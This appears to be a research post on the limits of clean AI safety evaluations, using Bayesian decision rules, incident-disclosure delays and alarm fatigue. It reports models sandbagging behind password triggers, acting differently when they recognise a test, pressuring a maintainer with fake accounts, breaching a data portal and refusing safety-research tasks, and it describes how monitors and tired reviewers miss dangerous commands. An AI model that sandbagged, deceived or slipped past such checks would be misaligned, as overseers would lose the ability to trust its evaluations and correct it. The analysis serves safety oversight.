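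That branch also looks less secure. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and AISI identified it, so it does not demonstrate the level of stealth DeepMind had in mind. But it shows a model attempting a deception that developers writing earlier safety cases could assume models were incapable of.

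### Capabilities that testers fail to bring out

An unsafe model can produce a clean evaluation because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not bring out its full capabilities. Better prompts, tools or training can raise a model's score a great deal, so a low score may not reflect what the model can do.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the evaluators' methods would bring it out 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 7%. If their methods would succeed 95% of the time, it would fall to 1.2%. Evaluators seldom know which success rate is closer to the truth.

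Clymer and colleagues consider training on worked examples the best available way to test what a model can do. If a model still fails at a task after training on examples of people doing it, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least in the way the examples show. But the model might have another way of doing the task, the examples might be too few or too similar, the training might fail for technical reasons, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. After release, somebody may also find a better way to use the model than the red team did.

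A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, where a model hides its true capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators can detect it. At AISI, a red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed honestly but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

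The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models, and the only model it did not flag was one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Measuring internal activity worked better than reading transcripts, but the measurements also reacted to the decoys' odd habits.

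In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This result is still useful for an inability argument, because a safety case needs to establish what a model can do, not whether it was holding back, and the training revealed what it could do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it is an unreliable way to detect it. The training examples have to come from the same kind of task, however. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not help, and neither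 did training them not to refuse. Developers can't use this method for a dangerous task unless they can produce at least one correct demonstration of it.

The experiment may be easier or harder than the real problem. Full performance may be easier to restore in a model with a password than in one that underperforms in pursuit of its own aims. But the red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed it. The game included only five models and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a detection rate.

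### Models that recognise tests

A model can produce a misleading record without hiding a capability if it behaves better when it suspects a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

If a model behaved well whenever it had this suspicion, only the other 4% of tests could reveal how it behaves without it, so a thousand clean tests would include only 40 informative ones. By the rule of three, a thousand clean tests rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but 40 rule out only rates above about 7%. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested and act no differently. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

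Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of evaluation awareness. It examined its models' internal activity during automated audits and counted how often a model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this happened in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The direction matters because a model might take more risks, not fewer, in what it believes is a simulation, and the audits would then exaggerate the danger.

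The uncertainty has already led AISI and Anthropic to disagree about a clean result. Both investigated after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good behaviour in the test, so the test results cannot show which explanation is right.

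Evaluators can make their tests more informative by checking whether models recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the safety research. A refusal may be a problem in itself, but it also removes an opportunity for covert sabotage, so the clean result rests on fewer trials than there were tasks. If a model refuses half the tasks, the upper limit on its rate of sabotage in the tasks it accepts doubles.

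A developer can answer that a deceptive model would probably have slipped at some point. Companies test early versions of a model as well as the finished one, and a less capable early version would be worse at hiding its deception. Years of development without a slip are then better evidence of safety than a single clean evaluation. This argument is strongest for weak models, and it is weaker if training has penalised the slips that testers could see.

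### Earlier systems as proof

Lee and colleagues' template for AI safety cases includes an example argument based on operating record. In the example, a company has used two language models, Y and Z, safely in production for over a year. System X is an updated version of them and matches or beats them on their safety benchmarks, so the company infers that X is safe too. Lee and colleagues call this inductive reasoning, which generalises from cases already observed. They caution that such reasoning depends on how well those cases represent future use and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

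The phrase "used safely" could mean that the company looked for harm and found none, or that nobody complained. When studies among the 112 that Lee and colleagues reviewed compared a system with an earlier one, they often did not report whether anyone had properly established that the earlier system was safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

A clean record for older systems is evidence only about faults that the new system shares with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that X is unsafe. Half of this comes from possible flaws inherited from Y and Z, which a year of using those systems would have revealed with 80% probability. The other half comes from new abilities that Y and Z did not have. After a year without incidents, the chance of an inherited flaw falls from 5% to about 1%, while the chance of a new one rises slightly, to 5.2%. The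 total is still 6.3%, mostly from the new abilities. Developers usually release a new model because it can do more, so the risk from new abilities is seldom small.

The physicist Richard Feynman described the best-known failure of such reasoning in his appendix to the official report on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past or eaten into the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA took the flight as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

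On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a structure has a safety factor only if it can bear more than the expected load without damage. If an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it doesn't collapse.

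There were also far too few flights to support the conclusion. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without a loss. The chance of that record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. Anyone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

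Managers at NASA discounted the warnings because there had been no disaster. AI companies face the same temptation whenever an agent breaks its limits without doing damage. One example is the unexpected messages between OpenAI's agents in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers who count only harm in a safety case would record such an episode as a success, when it would be better to list it as evidence against the system's safety.

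### Incidents that nobody has reported yet

An operating record can also look clean because incidents are reported late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An official who reviewed the government's own records in August would have found no sign of the breach. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

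The effect of a delay is easy to calculate. Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate and each becomes public d days later. When a system has been in use for T days, the share of its incidents that outsiders know about is

(T − d) / T

as long as T is greater than d. Before that, the share is zero.

| Time in use | Public after one week | After 15 days | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 88% | 75% | 0% |
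| 4 months | 94% | 88% | 25% |
| 6 months | 96% | 92% | 50% |
| 12 months | 98% | 96% | 75% |

Outsiders see only the incidents that a company has both detected and had time to disclose. Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate, and the company notices half of them and discloses those after three months. Four months after a system's release, only the incidents noticed in the first month are public, which is one in eight of the total. The problem is worst for new models, which most need a safety case. A company that replaces its models every few months may retire each one before much of its record is public.

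Delayed disclosure also makes trends misleading. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If disclosure usually takes three or four months, an October list would contain few cases from August and September even if the agents were misbehaving as often as before, so the lack of recent cases wouldn't show that their behavior had improved since the summer.

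Faster disclosure is possible. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models, during which Mythos 5 attacked a real project, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. AISI published its report on 4 August, about a week after the tests ended, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions. Readers can calculate a rate because AISI published the number of runs, which OpenAI did not do for its 19 cases. However, AISI was investigating its own short experiment, and a company may need longer to trace an agent's actions through months of ordinary work.

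California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a deadline like this does nothing for incidents that nobody notices. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach with minor effects may fall outside it. If a reporting scheme leaves out near misses, its records will have the same gap as NASA's reasoning about the shuttle.

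Regulators could also require developers to report every month, even when they have found no incidents. Each report would state how many runs the developer's agents had made, what share it had monitored, and how many incidents it had found. A missing report would then be a warning, as with GitLab's scheduled jobs. A count of zero would be evidence because readers would know how much monitoring had been done, whereas a public database could be empty for many reasons. The number of known incidents will probably rise when such a scheme starts, but this would not prove that the systems had become more dangerous.

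### When a clean result is good enough

These objections could be taken too far. No number of clean tests can prove that a dangerous capability is absent, so regulators who demanded proof would have to block every system, even plainly harmless ones. Barrett and colleagues fault DeepMind for not proving that its model wasn't sandbagging, but strictly speaking, nobody could prove that for any model. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that an unsafe system would have been unlikely to produce.

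Weak systems can meet this demand. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely sustain a coherent story and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe under any circumstances. A developer can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous by testing it on easier and easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails even the easy ones, there is a margin of safety between what it can do and what would be dangerous. That margin remains even if the testers considerably underestimate the model's abilities, because better prompts might lift it by one level of difficulty but probably not by five. A model that can't follow a simple plan also can't carry out an elaborate deception.

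UK AISI considers the argument in its own template good for systems with sufficiently low capabilities. It says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous, because sandbagging becomes more plausible near that level and small errors in the threshold or the proxy tasks begin to matter. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that evaluations of dangerous capabilities could provide strong evidence but will not scale to very powerful systems, because a system able to do half of the economy's intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Developers would then need to argue that their safeguards contain the system, or that it can be trusted.

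Operating records are similarly strong evidence when harm is frequent. Suppose a flaw hurts someone once in every 100,000 uses, and only 5% of these cases reach the developer. Ten million uses would lead to about 100 injuries and five reports. The chance of no reports would be 0.7%, so the absence of reports is strong evidence that the flaw does not exist, even though most injuries go unreported. If the flaw instead hurts someone once in ten million uses, the expected number of reports is 0.05, and the developer would receive none 95% of the time, however severe the harm.

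A year of use without reported incidents is good evidence that a chatbot does not routinely insult its users or give wrong dosages that patients notice. Safety cases go wrong when they use that record to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, because it is almost no evidence about an event that would happen only once, or only when a model had the opportunity and ability to cause it.

### Putting the system on trial

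Developers write safety cases to show that their systems are safe, so they tend to look for evidence in favour and can overlook hazards. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong.

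Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer submit a safety case and that independent experts write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. A regulator would read the two together and then decide, preferably after several rounds of reply and a discussion in person. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. They want regulators to pay for competent red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. They also want auditors to keep checking after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the original argument.

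A risk case addresses the main weakness of arguments from silence because it has to describe a specific unsafe system and explain how that system could have produced the same clean record. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might describe a model that needs no exceptional stealth, since one faulty update is enough. Barrett and colleagues did much of this work when they wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument. The work took six people about four person-months in total, which is a small effort compared with developing a leading model, but slow compared with how quickly companies release them.

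People who write a risk case also need access and independence. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report. The reviewers disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

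Even an unused veto affects how outsiders should interpret the absence of criticism. If a company can block damaging reviews, outsiders would see a year without any whether or not reviewers had found serious problems. How much a risk case that identifies no danger counts as evidence also depends on the conditions under which it was written. It adds little to the developer's own clean results if the writers had a week and a public summary, but a good deal more if they had months, access to the model itself and the freedom to publish.

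## Deciding when a missed fault costs more than a false alarm

In the running example, a 4.5% chance of a fault remains when a monitor with 60% recall gives no warning. Whether an overseer should accept the system at that point depends on how bad each mistake would be. Accepting a faulty system can harm people, while rejecting a sound one wastes work and delays its benefits. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from the first mistake divided by the loss from the second, so L is 100 if accepting a faulty system is a hundred times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

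Let the cost of one needless rejection be 1, and let P be the chance of a fault after the silence. Accepting the system then costs P × L on average, and rejecting it costs 1 − P. Accepting is at least as cheap when P × L ≤ 1 − P, which means

posterior odds of a fault ≤ 1/L

Kaur derives this rule for red-team tests. As a probability, the limit is 1/(1 + L), or about 9% for L = 10, 1% for L = 100 and 0.1% for L = 1,000. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to security alerts. It counts a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so analysts should investigate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being a real attack.

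Since the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of silence, the rule also gives the recall that a check needs before its silence can justify acceptance:

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − false alarm rate) / (L × prior odds)

Let L be how many times worse it is to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm. If 10% of systems are faulty and the check flags 5% of sound ones, accepting the systems that pass is justified only if the check catches at least about 15% of faults when L is 10, 91% when L is 100, and 99% when L is 1,000. A monitor that catches 60% of faults passes 40 faulty systems for every 855 sound ones, so accepting the systems it passes is justified only if L is at most 21. About 4.5% of those systems are faulty, which is more than four times the limit of about 1% when L is 100.

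The formula requires recall over all faults, including those hidden from the check. A check with 95% recall would justify acceptance up to L = 171. If a fifth of the possible faults are hidden, and the check flags them no more often than it flags sound systems, as in the earlier example, the limit drops to L = 37.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose the overseer can run a second check with 50% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and that L is 100. Some teams will release the system unless a check flags it, perhaps because they have promised a date. For them, the second check prevents an average loss of 0.045 × 0.5 × 100, or about 2.2, while its false alarms add an average loss of about 0.05. The check is therefore worth up to about 2.2 times the loss from one false alarm.

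An overseer who follows the rule would already have rejected the system. If the second check also raises no warning, and its misses are independent of the first monitor's, the chance of a fault falls only to 2.4%, which is still above the 1% limit. A check is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision, and this one is not, because the overseer would reject the system either way.

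| L | Best choice without the second check | Expected cost | Expected cost with it | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accept | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 20 | Accept | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 30 | Reject | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 100 | Reject | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

A further check is most valuable when the options have similar expected costs. At L = 100, a single further check would need about 80% recall to change the decision. Three checks with 50% recall would also be enough, because if none raised a flag, the chance of a fault would fall to 0.7%. Running all three and accepting only if none raises a flag lowers the expected cost from 0.96 to 0.70, so the checks are worth running if they cost less than 0.26 in total.

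These figures depend on misses being independent. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes the same assumption to justify its method of combining several audits of a scientific claim. In practice, misses often overlap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human testers, whose approval each command needed, with an automatic classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If the misses were independent, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16 of those 116.

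A second check can also re-examine the cases the first check flagged instead of those it passed, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works this way. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged. False alarms fall to 0.4%, but misses rise from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

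Whether the second stage is worth using depends on L and on how rare dangerous actions are. It avoids 8.1 false alarms per hundred harmless actions and adds 10.4 misses per hundred dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth using as long as a miss does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss can easily exceed that limit, because a false alarm here usually just makes the agent retry once. If a retry wastes ten seconds, 7,800 of them waste about 22 hours, and deleting a production database can easily do a company more harm than that.

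### Limits on error rates, and smoke detectors

People who don't want to estimate L or a prior often fix an error rate instead. In the approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed around 1930, the tester limits the rate of the more serious error and then picks the test that makes the other error least often. An overseer might require a monitor to miss at most 5% of faults and then choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms. This avoids arguments about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the same error rate can be strict or lax depending on the prior. If the false alarm rate is also 5%, silence from this monitor justifies acceptance up to L = 171 when the prior is 10%, but only up to L = 19 when it is 50%.

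A strict limit on missed faults may also require more human review than is practical. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a program score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. To ensure that no dangerous action ran without human approval, the program also had to send nearly all the safe ones for approval.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) controls the false omission rate, which is the share of faults among the cases that pass. This rate is 4.5% in the running example. It takes the prior into account, and a limit of 1% corresponds to L = 99. But the limit applies to the average over all the cases that pass, and some of them may be far riskier.

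Evolution seems to have produced a similar rule. Smoke detectors go off for burnt toast because a missed fire is much worse than a needless alarm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain and vomiting, overreact for the same reason. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. The acceptance rule gives the same threshold. A needless run wastes 100 calories, and staying put when there is a lion does 9,900 calories' more harm than running, so L is 9,900/100, or 99, and 1/(1 + L) is 1%.

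Nesse concludes that 99% of these responses will be false alarms. That figure applies to noises right at the threshold, and clearer signs of a lion will be false less often. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a detector is badly set. Better information can reduce false alarms without reducing safety, because it makes real danger easier to distinguish from harmless noise.

### Who decides what a mistake would cost

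Choosing L is a value judgment, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make such judgments. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. Fixing an error rate still requires this judgment. Rudner quotes Neyman's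 textbook, which calls the question of which error is more important to avoid "a subjective matter".

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. If tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, the evidence may be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. No single verdict suits both, so the scientist should give them the probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide whether to use the vaccine.

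Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability and that it does not look much like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state their laws without probabilities.

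Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), objects that scientists make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. In a 1978 study, toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have since read the same liver slides at least twice more, with different results. In 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead regulators to allow too much of it, while one who calls them all cancerous may lead regulators to restrict industry more than necessary. Regulators who see only the final counts can't correct for either habit. Hiding which rats received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver in other ways.

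In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument against a critic who rejects it for risk assessment, though they concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of it.

Evaluators of AI systems can learn from both Jeffrey and Douglas. A company that uses a model to draft emails and one that lets it operate a power station have very different loss ratios, so one verdict of "safe" can't serve both. Evaluators help both companies more by publishing the check's recall and false alarm rate. They should also publish how they classified borderline cases, since someone who dismisses every doubtful transcript will report a reassuring number. A developer deciding whether to release the model has to choose an L, even if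 nobody writes it down.

### When the costs and the prior are guesses

Nobody knows L or the prior exactly, and the required recall can move a great deal with either. These figures again assume a 5% false alarm rate:

| Prior chance of a fault | Recall needed for L = 10 | For L = 100 | For L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No check needed | 6% | 91% |
| 10% | 15% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

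L and the prior odds affect the decision only through their product. If either is ten times as high, the check can be allowed to miss only a tenth as large a share of faults.

However, an overseer often doesn't need precise values. Silence from the monitor with 60% recall justifies acceptance only up to L = 21, so people who estimate L at 50 and at 5,000 can agree that silence is not enough. They need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 21. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of allocating kidneys from deceased donors, handles the uncertainty by fixing seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reporting results for each. Over this range, the probability at which the decision changes falls from 91% to 10%. Fixing the ratios in advance also prevents researchers from picking the one that makes their method look best.

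An overseer who needs a single figure for L should average the plausible values, weighted by probability, because expected loss rises in proportion to L. If there is a 90% chance that L is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the average is 109. The less likely value contributes 100 of that 109, so an overseer who used the most likely value would accept far too readily.

### Very large losses

If L is a million and the prior is 10%, a check may miss no more than about one fault in 117,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require the check to catch every fault in a test of about 350,000 known faults. The decision rule may therefore seem to forbid everything that could conceivably end in disaster.

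The rule is severe only when the possible loss is large and nobody can show that its chance is tiny. If the chance that a spelling checker causes a catastrophe is one in a billion, L × prior odds is only 0.001, and the rule allows its release without any check. Jeffrey similarly criticizes the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He calls it an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent out to do harm. But he accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right, and regrets the lack of an account of when.

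*Removable Defects* (2026) argues that guarding against very large losses need not take much more work, because the effort of detection grows only with the logarithm of L, even though the allowed miss rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L. For example, if independent checks each have 50% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, each one that raises no alarm roughly halves the odds of a fault, so a tenfold increase in L calls for only about four more checks. But this relies on independence, which the testers and the classifier lacked. A detector that learns from examples also needs a number of labelled disasters that grows in proportion to L, and for the worst disasters there may be none.

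### Alarms that people stop reading

A high L favours a low threshold, which produces many alarms. But people who see too many alarms stop examining them, a problem known as alarm fatigue, so recall falls.

The effect was large among testers in the study of dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

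People refuse about 3% of permission requests in ordinary use. If we take this as the false alarm rate, approval from a reviewer who has already seen 50 requests has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.97, or 0.98, which would lower a 10% chance of danger only to 9.8%. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so the low refusal rate for single commands probably isn't due only to trust in the agent.

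Hospitals have the same problem, and their experience suggests that ranking alarms helps. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took longer to confirm alarms in busier hours. An increase of about five alarms an hour added a second to the typical delay for low-severity alarms, but it took an increase of 128 an hour to add a second for high-severity ones. The study did not measure whether staff missed anything.

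Because reviewers get tired, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the program sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, only 42% did. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so this shows what could happen, not how often it does. Turan also treated letting the worst actions through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a calculation that ignores fatigue would lead the overseer to send almost everything. The acceptance rule still holds in such cases, but the overseer has to apply it using the recall that reviewers will have at the volume of alarms the threshold produces.

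Companies are drawing similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions.

However, fewer requests may not be enough to restore attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. They received fewer requests for actions beyond the task than people using the other designs, but they approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

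### When waiting does harm too

Caution can also cause deaths, as it did when doctors were slow to adopt streptokinase. The rule counts the harm from delay as part of the cost of a false alarm, which lowers L.

Suppose a program that warns hospital staff of dangerous infections would save one life a week if it is sound, but would lead to 40 deaths before anyone withdrew it if it is faulty. If rejecting the program delays it by a week, L is 40, which is too high to accept it just because the monitor with 60% recall gave no warning. If rejecting it causes a month's delay, L is about 10, and the lack of a warning is enough to accept it. If the delay is six months, L is below 2, and with a 10% prior probability of a fault, the hospital should use the program without waiting for any check. A short delay for a better test is therefore much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

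L can be below 1. The kidney study's main results use a ratio of 0.5, meaning that the error classed as a miss is half as bad as the error classed as a false alarm. An overseer who assumes that a miss is always worse skips the comparison that the rule requires.

### Between accepting and rejecting

Instead of accepting or rejecting a case, an overseer can usually refer it to someone better informed. If a referral costs h and the reviewer is always right, referring is the best choice whenever h is less than both P × L and 1 − P. With L = 100 and h = 0.2, the overseer should refer any case with a chance of a fault between 0.2% and 80%, which includes the 4.5% case.

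Real reviewers miss some faults, which adds to the cost of referral. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, referring the 4.5% case costs about 3.9 in missed faults alone. That is slightly less than the 4.5 for accepting it outright and about four times the 0.96 for rejecting it.

Abstaining is also right when a cost is missing, because the rule then gives no answer. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small language models can apply the rule and notice when they can't. The models estimated probabilities for cases from 20 datasets, such as the probability that a student would drop out, and then chose an action given the costs of both errors. They often acted against their own estimates, and changed those estimates when shown the costs, even though the evidence was the same. Training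 on worked decisions made them much more consistent.

Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. Models trained to detect a missing cost learned to name it and decline to decide, but became worse at deciding cases that included both costs. For five of the six models, the best arrangement was to have one model check that both costs were present and another make the decision.

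Another option is to release the system in stages. Suppose the system with a 4.5% chance of a fault goes to 5% of its users first, with a 90% chance of discovering any fault before the others get it. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a faulty system now causes an average loss of 14.5 instead of 100. The expected loss falls from 4.5 to 0.65, which is below the 0.96 for rejection, so the staged release is the best choice if the loss from delaying access for the other users is less than about 0.3. Anthropic introduced its classifier in stages, with a preview for one group of customers in March 2026 and general release in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Staging does little against a fault that could do all its damage through a single user, or that would not appear during the first stage.

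Overseers can also lower L by making actions reversible. If people could notice and undo 95% of the damaging mistakes, and each repair were about as burdensome as a false alarm, an L of 100 would fall to about 6. The 10% chance of a fault in the running example would then be acceptable without any check. Anthropic's classifier, for example, does not examine an agent's edits to files inside the user's project, because version control, which stores earlier versions, lets people review them later. It concentrates on actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that requests for approval should show whether the action can be undone.

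The 95% must be the share of mistakes that someone notices in time and can undo. If an agent deletes the wrong records and no warning appears, a backup kept for 30 days won't help a customer who asks for those records on day 31.

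## Finding out whether a warning would have appeared

The decision rule requires a figure for recall, which an overseer can't get from a channel's silence and has to get by testing the channel. The simplest tests show only whether a warning could have appeared at all. Estimating how many faults the channel misses takes more work, and sometimes it is best to inspect the system directly instead.

### Writing down the signs of failure first

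Before an agent starts work, its overseers can list the failures they most fear and note where each would show, how soon, and who would hear about it. This requires only people who know the system, and it identifies any listed failures that no channel would reveal. The absence of warnings about those failures has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not they have occurred.

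Suppose a team lists ten ways in which a coding agent could do harm and can't name a warning for three of them. If those three account for 30% of the chance of a fault, recall can't exceed 70%, however good the monitor is. If the monitor catches 95% of the other faults, its overall recall is 66.5%. In the running example, silence then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.8%, rather than to the 0.6% it would reach if the monitor caught 95% of all faults.

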